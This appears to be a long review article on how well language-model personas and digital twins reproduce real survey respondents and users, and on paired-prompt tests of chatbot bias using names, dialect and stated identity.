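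*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) measures caricature using two conditions. The first, individuation, means that a persona's answers can be distinguished from those of a default persona. The second is exaggeration, which *Shachi* (2025), a framework for simulations with language models, describes as how far the text amplifies features tied to the persona and topic. Individuation alone isn't a fault, since real groups also differ. With GPT-4, caricature was most likely for political and marginalised groups, and for general, uncontroversial topics. Perhaps the model could generate little about such topics from a persona's point of view, so it wrote about the persona's identity instead.

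Both scores compare model-written texts with each other, so an evaluator can screen personas for caricature without recruiting anyone. For the same reason, a good score doesn't show that members of the group would give those answers.

Simulated people are also too consistent from one topic to the next. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared personas from 28 models with respondents to the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, on 52 questions about attitudes. The personas' attitudes depended on one another substantially more than people's do. If simulated raters are this consistent, some will approve of a chatbot's answers on almost every topic and others on almost none, so adding topics to the test would reveal less than it would with people.

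### Comparison with simple baselines

An accuracy score for simulated people means little without a baseline. For demographic personas, the most useful baseline is a demographic lookup, which returns the most common answer among real people with the same attributes. A language model that is no more accurate than the lookup adds nothing about individuals beyond what a table of survey results provides.

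Chen and colleagues ran this comparison on ten questions from the General Social Survey and sixteen from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. They used half of the real respondents to build the baselines and tested on the other half. The lookup for the American survey matched people by education, race, sex and political views, and used broader categories when fewer than 20 people matched. They asked two Claude and two Llama models for a single answer in one prompt and for the probability of each answer in another.

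On the American survey, the lookup was right 58.9% of the time. The best model tied with it, and a logistic regression using the demographic attributes reached 62.2%. On the World Values Survey, the lookup was right 38.8% of the time, while the four models were right 17.0% to 24.9% of the time when they gave a single answer. The models still scored below the lookup when near misses received partial credit.

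The personas' demographics also predicted the models' answers far too well. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulated answers. For attitudes to gender roles, the figures were about 10% among people and 60–69% in the models. These percentages (η²) cover only three American questions, because η² requires answers with a natural order. On another measure of association that works for all ten questions, a persona's politics, race, sex, education or region predicted Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers significantly too well in 22 of 40 cases.

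Besides flattening answers, the personas exaggerated the gaps between groups. For example, people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 percentage points on whether government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's personas differed by 74 points. The median inflation factor ranged from 1.3 to 4.7, depending on the model and survey. Sonnet also got the most extreme group wrong in half of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones.

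Small samples probably cause part of this inflation. Chen and colleagues simulated about 100 people per question, compared them with the full surveys, and describe no correction for the difference in size. The share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in banks ranges from 13% to 24% across seven political categories. Even if the real share were 18% in all seven, the highest and lowest shares in samples of 14 people per category would typically differ by more than 25 points.

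The problem could be much worse for countries. The international sample had about 91 people per question. If they came from all 63 countries, η² would average 69% even when country had no effect. Confidence intervals from resampling the same people don't remove this bias. But chance can't plausibly account for the largest errors, such as the 67% for confidence in banks or the 74-point gap, so there is still evidence of real exaggeration, though its typical size is less certain.

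*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) used an even simpler baseline, which assigns every group the survey's average answer. The study compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada on seven topics, including health, employment and politics. Answers from demographic personas were less accurate than this baseline. The models did worse for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. They also rarely matched the surveys on which groups differ most.

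A model can estimate the difference between groups correctly and still predict each group's answers less accurately than the survey average does. Suppose 45% of one group and 55% of an equally large one say yes. The survey average of 50% is off by 5 points for each group. A model that estimates 60% and 70% gets the 10-point gap right but is off by 15 points for each group, because it overestimates how many people say yes overall.

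*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) provides evidence that some models can partly predict how a group's answers differ from the whole population's. On 113 poll questions broken down by party, the overall result estimated a party's answer as well as asking 11 of its members. Adding the gap that a GPT or Claude model predicted between the party and the whole population made the estimate as good as asking 14 to 65 members, even when the model estimated the two separately. Party is an easy case, though, because American parties differ on so many issues. The overall result is much harder to improve on for men and women, whose opinions are usually closer.

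For a new question about a chatbot, the evaluator may have no human answers, and then neither baseline is available. The comparison is still useful on older questions about similar subjects, because a model that fails on those is unlikely to do better on the new one.

### Why studies disagree about the gaps

Several studies have found the opposite of Chen and colleagues' result. The most detailed, *Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026), tested eleven open-weight models on a Pew survey about economic inequality and an international survey about national identity, using American respondents for both. The typical simulated gap was about a fifth as large as the real one. A logistic regression given the same information recovered 74% of the typical gap in the Pew survey and 55% in the international survey.

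In the main runs, the models also received eight of each respondent's earlier answers. With demographics alone, they reproduced about as many of the real differences as they did with the earlier answers (40% in the Pew survey and 34% in the international one), so the earlier answers did not cause the compression, or at least not all of it.

Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, likewise found that groups that disagree in reality often give similar answers when models play them. By contrast, Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate differences between groups and make some answers look nearly universal.

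The topic explains some of the disagreement. In the Pew survey, the typical model reproduced 76% of the real differences in people's circumstances, such as debts and savings, but only 22% of the differences in their attitudes. Income predicts savings almost by definition, while people with the same income disagree about politics. The models also reversed some differences in attitudes. Catholics were 34 percentage points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government isn't responsible for making sure retired people have enough income, but in seven of the eleven models' answers, atheists were more likely than Catholics to say this.

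Models can misrepresent people's circumstances as well as their attitudes. Ratto found that models erased group differences in access to services and other lived experience on some questions, and made differences by education, sex and race or ethnicity larger on others.

Whether a model seems to shrink or exaggerate the gaps between groups also depends on which groups are compared. Wang, Shan and Ku studied only pairs of groups whose real gap is at least 5 points. Chen and colleagues included groups that hardly differ, and their most striking examples are of this kind. If a model's gaps were unrelated to the real ones, they would seem too small when only large real gaps were studied and too large when only small ones were. Bhattacharyya and colleagues' results suggest that this is part of the reason the two studies differ. The correlation between real and simulated disagreement was weak or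 negative in all their tasks, and as low as −0.37 for GPT-4o when groups rated websites. Rescaling all the gaps by one factor would not correct a model with such weak or negative correlations.

How closely personas match people also depends on the model. In five model families that Wang, Shan and Ku tested at two sizes, the larger version reproduced 6 to 18 percentage points more of the real differences in the Pew survey. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the larger Claude model was more over-determined than the smaller one. Larger models may respond more strongly to demographic labels, which would help them reproduce real differences between groups but also lead them to produce false ones. Ratto found that models sometimes distort the same group's answers to the same question in different ways, so results for one model may not hold for its successor.

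The last difference is the answer format. Wang, Shan and Ku recorded the probability the model gave to each option, so a simulated person with a 60% chance of saying yes counted as 60% yes, whereas a single-answer prompt records the same person as either yes or no. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) removed most of the remaining variation by running its base prompt ten times for each respondent and keeping the most common answer.

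Asking models for probabilities brought Chen and colleagues' simulated answers much closer to the overall distribution of human answers. On the American survey, the divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, fell from 0.056–0.090 to 0.011–0.023. But over-determination fell only for some models. It fell for the larger Llama model on both surveys and rose for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the American one, so an evaluator can't assume that a closer overall match makes the answers of each group more accurate.

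### Possible causes

One proposed cause is that models learn about groups from outsiders. People rarely state their identity when they write online, so a text that mentions a group may well be by someone outside it. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson suggest that this could affect White people because they seldom mention their own race, and people with impaired vision because others write about them so often. In support, the models' portrayals of Black men and women often moved closer to those groups' own answers when the prompt identified the persona by a name, such as Darnell Pierre, instead of by group. Learning from outsiders would explain misportrayal better than flattening, since outsiders also disagree with one another.

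Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson blame flattening on the training objective. Language models learn by minimising cross-entropy, a penalty for giving a low probability to the text that actually follows, and they argue that this rewards the most likely answer over others. The argument is weak as it stands, because this kind of training should in principle preserve disagreement. If the answer is yes in 60% of the relevant texts and no in 40%, the penalty is smallest when the model gives yes a probability of exactly 60%. Raising that probability to 99% would increase the average penalty from 0.67 to 1.85.

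The later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant is a more likely cause. Amin and colleagues compared the same models before and after this training. The variance of the models' estimates fell by a factor of about ten, while their bias generally grew. These were repeated estimates of a group's average, so the result is only indirect evidence about the variety of simulated people. Training to refuse or moralise is probably not the whole explanation, because one of the flattened models from 2023 had been tuned on data without such responses.

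Reasoning before answering can also make a model's estimates less accurate. When Amin and colleagues turned on the models' reasoning modes, some estimates got worse, particularly for non-binary people. The reasoning traces suggest that the models shifted from estimating what the group would think to applying a definition of toxicity themselves. A simulated rater that reasons this way would report the model's judgment of toxicity instead of the group's.

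The prompt is another possible cause. Chen and colleagues told the models to "predict how this specific person would answer", based only on the profile. If 60% of people with that profile say yes, always answering yes is right 60% of the time, while giving yes and no in the correct proportions is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). The best prediction for each person therefore produces an unrealistic population, in which everyone with the same profile gives the same answer. A demographic lookup has the same flaw. Choosing a prompt for its accuracy on individuals may make flattening worse, and *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* reports that this trade-off can occur.

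A model given only demographics has nothing else to base its answers on, but giving it more information doesn't necessarily make it rely on them less. Wang, Shan and Ku kept each respondent's eight earlier answers in the prompt and swapped the demographic profiles among respondents. The model's new answers reproduced 36% of the real group differences in the Pew survey when grouped by the swapped profiles, but only 12% when grouped by the respondents' true attributes.

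The effect was especially clear for income. Real people earning at least $100,000 were 45 percentage points more likely to own investments outside a retirement account than those earning $30,000 to $50,000. In the typical model's answers, this gap was 51 points when respondents were grouped by the income stated in their prompts, and 2 points when they were grouped by their actual income.

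## Whether richer profiles and other prompting methods help

Defenders of simulated people can reply to this evidence that a language model given only a woman's age, race and education can do little except respond as a member of her group. If it is also given her opinions, habits and history, it might respond as she would.

A remedy can improve a simulation's averages, its spread or its predictions for individuals, and it can improve one of these without the others. In this invented example, three simulations predict how four people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7:

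| Invented answers | Average | Standard deviation | Correlation with real answers | Average error per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people: 2, 3, 5, 6 | 4 | 1.6 | | |
| Average answer for everyone: 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 0 | Undefined | 1.5 |
| Right answers, wrong people: 5, 2, 6, 3 | 4 | 1.6 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Nearly the right order, too high: 5, 5, 7, 7 | 6 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 2.0 |

Predicting the average answer for everyone produces the smallest error per person, but it contains no information about individuals. If the evaluator needs only the overall distribution of ratings, it doesn't matter whether the synthetic answers are assigned to the wrong people, as long as the distribution is right. To learn which users dislike a chatbot's answers, the evaluator also needs the correlation between people's predicted and actual answers.

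### Digital twins

A digital twin is a persona built from one real person's interview or earlier answers. To score it, researchers withhold some of that person's answers, have the model predict them and count the matches. People sometimes change their answers, so researchers may also repeat the questions later and compare the twin's accuracy with the person's own consistency.

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults about their lives and views for roughly two hours each. The participants also completed the General Social Survey, a personality questionnaire, five economic games with real money and five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 played each participant using different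 amounts of information.

With demographics alone, the model predicted 60.4% of the survey answers correctly, hardly better than always choosing the sample's most common answer (59.3%). Its accuracy was 69.4% with the interview, 69.3% with the person's other survey answers and 72.8% with both. When asked again, participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time.

Dividing the twins' 72.8 by the retest's 79.5 gives a score of 92%, but predicting the most common answer scores 75% on the same measure. A fairer summary is that the twins covered about two thirds of the distance between the most common answer and the retest. Predictions can also be more accurate than the retest. If someone answers yes to a question 80% of the time, two of her answers will match only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a prediction of yes will be right 80% of the time.

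Richer profiles also improved the averages and the spread:

| Measure | Demographics only | Interview and survey | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in average answers, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Spread, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
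| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

So thin prompts cause about half of the problem by most of these measures. The twins also agreed with the real person 3.6 percentage points more often than with a prediction from that person's demographics. Personas based on a short paragraph that participants wrote about themselves agreed with the demographic prediction 15.6 points more often than with the person. A full two-hour interview may be unnecessary, because about three quarters of its gain in accuracy remained after a random 80% of each transcript was removed.

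The economic games are the exception, as the interview and survey didn't improve predictions there. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics, 0.29 with the interview and survey, and 0.28 when guessing the sample's average. The model's choices were closer than people's to the one that earns the most money, and giving it more information about them didn't change this. Interviews may show what people value but not how they act when money is at stake.

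Five of the eleven authors have a stake in companies that simulate people, although they designed the study and collected the data before those companies existed. They added the survey-based twins and the measures of distortion after preregistering the study.

### The Funhouse Mirrors study

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave twins a harder test. They started with Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of about 2,000 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions on demographics, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences. They then invited the same people to 19 new preregistered studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share a news article. GPT-4.1 answered the same questions as each participant.

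| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic attributes | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale. Full profiles were no better than demographics alone on this measure, since a difference of 0.002 could easily be chance. They did improve the correlation, so they helped rank people but did not bring the predicted answers closer to the real ones.

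The twins varied less than people did in 154 of the 164 outcomes. Their average answers were off by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues equate with the error of a sample of about 10 people. They describe five distortions:

- **Insufficient individuation:** The twins' answers were closer to those of the model with no persona (0.175 of the scale apart) than to the real person's (0.252).
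- **Stereotyping:** Their answers were closer still to those of the demographic personas (0.132).
- **Representation bias:** They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.
- **Ideological bias:** They trusted other people more than their human counterparts did, and were more accepting of hiring algorithms and targeted advertising.
- **Hyper-rationality:** They tended to know the correct answer to factual questions and avoided some common errors of judgment.

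The evidence for the first two distortions is weaker than it looks, because human answers contain random variation that no prediction can match, while two sets of answers from one model share its biases. Even a good twin could therefore be closer to another simulation than to a person. But the low correlations and the missing variation don't depend on this comparison. The last two distortions could directly affect an alignment evaluation. Simulated raters who like technology may be too lenient towards an AI system, and simulated users who know too much may never be misled by one.

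The correlation was weak partly because the 500 answers in each profile apparently contained little information about these outcomes. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional machine-learning model on the full profiles and other participants' answers to the same new questions. Its correlation stayed below 0.29 even when it was trained on 650 people. The twins did as well as that model trained on about 180 people, without using any human answers to the new questions.

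This probably explains much of the difference from Park and colleagues' results. Their survey-based twins could use a person's answers to other questions in the same survey. Their interviews contained the answers to about one in ten of the scored questions and some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. Peng and colleagues asked about subjects that their profiles hardly covered. Park and colleagues also used a newer model, but switching to GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro didn't improve Peng and colleagues' twins in the Funhouse Mirrors study. For simulating chatbot users, a person's past conversations with chatbots would probably be more useful than 500 answers about personality and economics.

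*Personas Are Not People* (2026) objects more broadly to fixed profiles because people act differently in different roles, such as parent and employee. A persona that "distrusts authorities" will reject every version of an alert, even though the same person would follow it in some roles. The paper also argues that no fixed persona, however detailed, can reproduce more than a group's typical response. Park and colleagues' survey results contradict that. But predicting withheld answers to the same kind of survey doesn't show that a twin would behave like the person in a new situation, and the twins' failure in the economic games suggests that it may not.

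The poor results Smith reported for the Pew Research Center also came from digital twins. Richer profiles had uneven effects in the Artificial Societies benchmark.

### Invented life stories

Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. A much cheaper alternative is to have a language model write a first-person life story that fits a demographic profile. The story is meant to give the simulator a coherent character instead of a list of labels.

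*MetaPersona* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested such backstories on a task in which people judge whether headlines are real or fake. Compared with demographics alone, backstories increased the average error from 0.257 to 0.304 with GPT-5.2 and from 0.192 to 0.203 with Claude Haiku 4.5, but reduced it from 0.235 to 0.217 with DeepSeek-V3.2. On two other tasks, backstories helped in some comparisons and hurt in others.

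*Distribution-First Population Simulation* (Özkan, 2026) found a clearer loss with profiles of 2,414 Turkish respondents to the World Values Survey. Fidelity, which is 100 when the simulated and human distributions are identical, fell by 10 to 11 points, and the spread of the answers fell to 20–37% of the human level.

A longer persona isn't necessarily a richer one, because an invented backstory adds only the model's assumptions, while an interview adds facts about a person. The free-form descriptions in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* made simulated voters more Democratic by adding such assumptions.

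### Attributes chosen for the task

Ye and colleagues propose a different remedy. They argue that most personas contain the wrong attributes, because researchers choose the same demographics whatever the task. Whether someone believes false headlines, for example, depends partly on how much they stop to reflect. MetaPersona looks for such attributes in published research:

1. GPT-5.2 extracts variables and the relationships between them from the titles and abstracts of 11,638 studies of people.
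2. For a new task, the system selects the 20 most relevant studies and links their variables in a graph that runs from demographics through psychological attributes to the outcome.
3. It keeps the attributes with the most links, usually three.
4. It draws a value of each attribute for every profile, using a copula so that the values depend on the person's demographics and on one another.

With all three models, this method gave the smallest errors of the four tested on the headline task. The average bias fell from 0.15–0.25 with demographics alone to 0.03–0.12, on a scale from 0 to 1. On a second task, about attitudes to income redistribution, the results were mixed. On a third, about software developers' views of AI tools, agreement with the real respondents rose from below 0.1 to between 0.31 and 0.40, measured by weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement.

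That last gain is surprising because MetaPersona infers the psychological attributes from a person's demographics, so they add no information about that person. The improvement must come from better use of information that the other prompts also had. Another weakness is that GPT-5.2 supplies many of the assumptions about how strong a relationship is or how a trait varies in the population, because abstracts seldom report these. Ye and colleagues describe the work as in progress, and the result needs replication.

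A language model could also suggest which attributes a persona lacks. *Is He Extroverted?* (2026) tests this ability and finds that it generally improves with model size. The paper does not establish whether adding the missing attributes makes a simulation more accurate.

### Personas from behaviour

Records of people's behaviour avoid some of the problems of self-reports. *PAARS* (2025) builds personas from anonymised shopping sessions and gives language models tools for searching and buying. The personas made the simulated shopping more like human shopping, although a gap remained.

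In *The Persona Fidelity Gap*, even personas based on real behaviour had less diverse preferences than real users. The study compared simulated shoppers with about 268,000 people who had reviewed products on Amazon. It used a Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one product to another depends on the difference between their scores, to represent each person's preferences as a position in a common space. It then placed the personas in the same space.

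Simulated shoppers may still be able to compare two designs. *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (Benomar, Perelli and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Amazon, using personas built from shopping records to predict which of two designs real customers had preferred in 40 past experiments. The predictions were correct in 75% of the tests that measured clicks and 80% of those that measured subscriptions. Personas built from a separate, public set of shopping records scored 70% and 90%, and those based on survey data scored 60% and 75%. With only 20 tests of each type, the differences between persona sets could be due to chance. The researchers also excluded tests without a clear winner, which are harder to predict.

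How the personas were asked made a bigger difference. They were right in 75% of the click tests when they saw both designs together and rated them, compared with 40% when they rated each design separately. Simulated raters can also compare two chatbots' answers side by side. But a simulated user normally talks to one system at a time, so the result gives less support for comparing systems through separate conversations.

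The click tests also show that using richer profiles can conflict with the aim of matching a population. Personas based on very active customers were right in 75% of the tests, compared with 60% for a more representative set with less information about each person. Again, the gap is small for 20 tests, but any evaluator who builds personas from usage records will have more data on heavy users than on occasional ones.

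### Asking for a distribution

Amin and colleagues' method of asking for a percentage also works for questions with several options, where the model estimates the share of people who would choose each one. In *What Would GPT Click* (2026), a study of where people first click on a web page, simulated participants together chose an average of only 1.16 different options per task. In 96% of the tasks, simulating participants individually matched the real clicks less closely than using one "mega-persona" for the whole population.

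Özkan tested the method on three families of models. Fidelity rose by about 7 to 10 points in all three, but the standard deviation went from 40–56% of the human level to 126–137%. Narrowing the distribution without changing its average brought the standard deviation down to 111% and raised fidelity by another 2.1 points.

A distribution of answers doesn't predict how any individual would answer. Özkan therefore assigns each profile an answer that fits both the distribution and the profile's attributes. This restores variation among simulated raters, but it doesn't show that each answer is matched to the kind of person who would give it. Personas that give realistic survey answers may also still behave unrealistically. When personas calibrated to survey data had to book a flight, 80% took the cheapest option, though those with higher incomes chose comfort more often.

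### Fine-tuning and larger models

Fine-tuning trains a language model further on real people's answers, so that it learns how often people with a given profile choose each option. Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, on some participants' profiles and answers and tested it on others. When the profiles included interviews and surveys, the model correctly predicted 75.2% of the General Social Survey answers and closed a median of 69% of the gap between demographic personas and people on eight measures of distortion. Prompting Claude Opus 5.5 with the same information closed 53.5% of the gap. Fine-tuning on demographics alone gave 62.2% accuracy and closed 28% of the gap, so the method needs informative profiles.

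Fine-tuning also requires human answers to the questions the model will be asked. An evaluator who has those answers may not need a language model, because decision trees trained on the survey data reached 72.6%. The answers can also help correct a simulation directly. In the economic games, the fine-tuned model gave nearly everyone the same answer.

There is little evidence yet that fine-tuning helps with new questions. In Peng and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the original 500 questions did no better overall on the new studies than the standard model. Twins based on Centaur, a model fine-tuned to predict human behaviour, did worse.

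Larger models help less than better information. Without fine-tuning, Qwen scored 69.0% with interviews and surveys, while the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5 scored 60.4% with demographics. Newer models don't always produce a more realistic spread of answers either. Park and colleagues found that the older GPT-4o compressed the answers of demographic personas very little. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compared 18 models of different sizes with a survey of American voters. Performance varied greatly between models, and the results were highly sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

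| Remedy | Averages | Spread | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews and earlier answers | Better on familiar survey topics | Better, but still too small | Better on related questions, little gain on new ones |
| Invented backstories | Usually worse | Worse in the Turkish data | Mixed |
| Task-specific attributes | Better on headlines, mixed elsewhere | Not measured separately | Better on two of three tasks |
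| Behavioural records | Often the right direction in design tests | Still too small | Not established |
| Asking for a distribution | Better overall fit | Too large without correction | No prediction |
| Fine-tuning on the same questions | Better | Better | Best results on survey answers |
| Larger or newer models | No consistent gain | No consistent gain | No consistent gain |

### Whether models remember the surveys

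Some of these successes could come from leakage, meaning that a model's training data included the survey results it appears to predict. Published reports contain national averages, differences between groups and well-known experimental effects, but not the answers of individual participants in Park and colleagues' study, whose data are available only through a controlled process. Leakage is also a poor explanation for the gain from interviews, because the same model did much worse when it had only demographics. The interviews themselves could have revealed survey answers, so the researchers checked 54,694 pairs of interview and survey questions for overlap and removed 27 survey questions.

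Asking for a distribution is more exposed to leakage, because surveys publish their results in that form. Özkan had a model predict a past Turkish election from people's values. Its predicted distribution was closer to the official result than the respondents' own reported votes were, which Özkan attributes to the model recalling the result. When the model instead played individual voters, the largest party's share rose from 42.6% to 88.0%.

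Özkan also changed details in the prompts to see whether the model reasoned about them. A relevant change moved the average opinion by 1.13 points on a ten-point scale, but an irrelevant one moved it by 1.49, so a change in the model's answers after new information doesn't by itself show that it is reasoning about how people would react.

Peng and colleagues saw a similar pattern with the default effect, people's tendency to stay with a preselected option. The twins showed it strongly in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one. In Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, demographic personas came within about 4 percentage points on approval of Donald Trump, a question pollsters ask constantly, but predicted answers to novel questions badly. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that the personas reversed which side was ahead on a novel question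 about local zoning rules, and concludes that giving a model more information doesn't reliably help.

Questions about a new chatbot will usually be more like the zoning question than the one about Trump. Evaluators should therefore test any remedy on human answers not yet published when the model's training ended. Elections provide one such test. In Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, synthetic data missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points across 14 races, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. The synthetic polls showed no sign of an advantage, though Verasight sells surveys of real people and a difference of 1.9 points over 14 races could be due to chance.

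## Signalling a user's group in a single test prompt

In a paired-prompt test, the evaluator sends the same request twice, changing only a signal of the user's group, and compares the responses. Poole-Dayan and colleagues, for example, use short bios to signal the group.

Language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a single pair of responses, one to a woman and one to a man, proves little. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request for "ECE" projects, which a chatbot may read as education or as engineering. If it picks between the two at random for everyone, the woman will still get education projects and the man engineering ones in a quarter of the pairs, and the reverse will happen in another quarter. The paper therefore subtracts the second rate from the first, so that chance differences cancel out.

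### From a paired gap to a group gap

A paired test shows only that the system reacts to a signal. The gap between real groups also depends on how often their members send that signal and what they ask for.

Suppose a chatbot fails on 4% of prompts in standard English and on 9% of the same prompts in a dialect, a paired gap of 5 points. If the group that speaks the dialect uses it in 10% of its prompts, the chatbot fails on 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 9% = 4.5% of the group's prompts. The dialect therefore adds 0.5 points to the gap between this group and everyone else, but a member who always writes in the dialect faces the full 5-point gap.

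Now suppose that, in standard English, the chatbot fails on 10% of medical requests and 2.5% of others. If 20% of everyone else's requests are medical, the chatbot fails on 4% of their requests overall. If 30% of the group's requests are medical, the group's failure rate would be 4.75% even if its members wrote in standard English. Paired tests would miss this 0.75-point gap because both prompts in a pair make the same request. It's debatable whether this counts as unequal treatment, but members of the group still get bad answers more often.

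The signal adds Σp(r)·s(r)·d(r) to the group's failure rate, where p(r) is the share of the group's prompts that make request r, s(r) is the share of those that carry the signal, and d(r) is the signal's effect on the failure rate for r. A paired test measures only d(r), and only for the requests it includes. A developer could estimate p(r) and s(r) from a sample of real prompts by users whose group is known.

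### What each signal changes

| Signal | What the evaluator changes | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| Stated identity | A label, such as "I'm Black" | Whether the user seems to want a tailored answer |
| Name | One word | Apparent age, class, religion or nationality |
| Dialect | Grammar, spelling and vocabulary | Formality, reading level and sometimes meaning |
| Remembered profile | Stored facts about the user | Job, interests and other details |
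| Earlier conversation | Several messages | Topic, length and tone |
| Details of life | A fact associated with a group | Whatever else that fact suggests, such as health or income |

A stated identity is the easiest signal to control, but people rarely mention their race before asking a question. Names are more natural but ambiguous. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) points out that Jean is a woman's name in English and a man's in French, and that Sameer suggests a Hindu in some communities and a Muslim in others. It instead signals identity through details such as wrinkles, which suggest age.

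Remembered profiles imitate the facts that some chatbots store about their users. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) tested 15 models by putting such profiles in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. In the first experiment, details such as a job at a regional university made it hard to isolate the effect of demographics, so the later experiments systematically varied gender, age, religion and ethnicity.

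### Changing the signal on real prompts

Eloundou and colleagues' study, from OpenAI, was the first large fairness evaluation to use real chat traffic. The researchers took the first messages from about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations and generated new responses as if the user had a different name. They used only first messages because a different response could have changed what the user wrote next. The names suggested a gender and one of four racial or ethnic groups, and GPT-4o graded the pairs of responses. When the researchers told GPT-4o which response went to which group, it labelled nearly any difference a harmful stereotype, so they hid the groups from it.

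On random chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. It was highest for open-ended tasks, and exceeded 2% when GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote stories. Response quality did not differ significantly. The gender results are the most reliable, because the grader's scores correlated strongly with people's ratings (0.86). For comparisons between Hispanic and White names, the correlation was only 0.34.

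With GPT-4o mini, the rates were about twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from the user's custom instructions. One possible reason is that the system message for custom instructions includes a statement that the profile is irrelevant to 99% of requests.

ChatGPT knew the user's name in about 15% of chats at the time. If those chats were typical, a rate below 0.1% when ChatGPT knew the name means that names caused harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.015% of all chats. This estimate covers only the effect of names, and Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses differences in what groups write about and how they write.

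OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 uses a newer version of the test, with over 600 prompts chosen because GPT-4o mini often gave biased responses to them. OpenAI describes these prompts as roughly ten times as hard as normal traffic and divides the result by 10 to estimate bias in typical use. The conversion is rough, because prompts that were ten times as hard for GPT-4o mini may not be ten times as hard for a newer model.

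An evaluator without access to private chats can use public posts. *Safer for Whom?* (2026) takes real questions from an eating disorder support forum and adds made-up template bios that vary the user's gender, race, body mass index and vulnerability to eating disorders. A good chatbot should change its response for some of these traits. Diet advice that is harmless for most people could be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder, so the evaluator has to judge whether each response is safe for the user described, as well as whether responses match across bios.

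### Dialect

The best-known test of dialect comes from *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024). The study adapted the matched-guise technique, in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. It prompted twelve models, up to GPT-4, with 2,019 tweets in African American English or their standard English translations, and asked for judgments of the writers. It then repeated the test with unrelated tweets in each dialect, which is less controlled but keeps the differences in topic that go with dialect in real life.

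In one experiment, the models had to convict or acquit a defendant based only on the defendant's text. They convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For first-degree murder, they chose death over life in prison 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. Yet when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were asked directly about African Americans, their strongest associations were all positive, such as "brilliant" and "passionate". A test that relied only on stated identity would have missed the prejudice. These models are now old, and the test measures judgments about a writer, not the quality of answers a writer would receive.

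Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two small open-weight models to continue sentences about gender, race, religion and politics, and signalled the user's identity either by stating it or by writing the instruction in a dialect. The models refused more often when the prompt stated that the user was Black, and less often when it was written in dialect. But the responses to dialect were more negative on sensitive topics, so fewer refusals don't necessarily mean better treatment.

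### Why one signal is not enough

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested names, dialect, earlier conversations and stated identity as signals of a user's group, using 14.8 million prompts. The prompts asked three models, including GPT-5.2, for advice on health, salaries and the law, with questions whose correct answers don't depend on race or gender. For each question, the researchers measured how far each signal shifted the answer from the one given without a signal. The choice of signal mattered more than the choice of group. The shifts had a correlation of 0.98 between Black and White users with the same signal, but only 0.66 between different signals for the same group.

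The direction of the racial gap also depended on the signal. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two signals gave clearly opposite gaps. A test with a single signal would have given a different result from the majority of signals 32% of the time for race and 23% for gender. The majority isn't necessarily right, though, because it depends on which signals the researchers included, and their three lists of names gave almost identical results.

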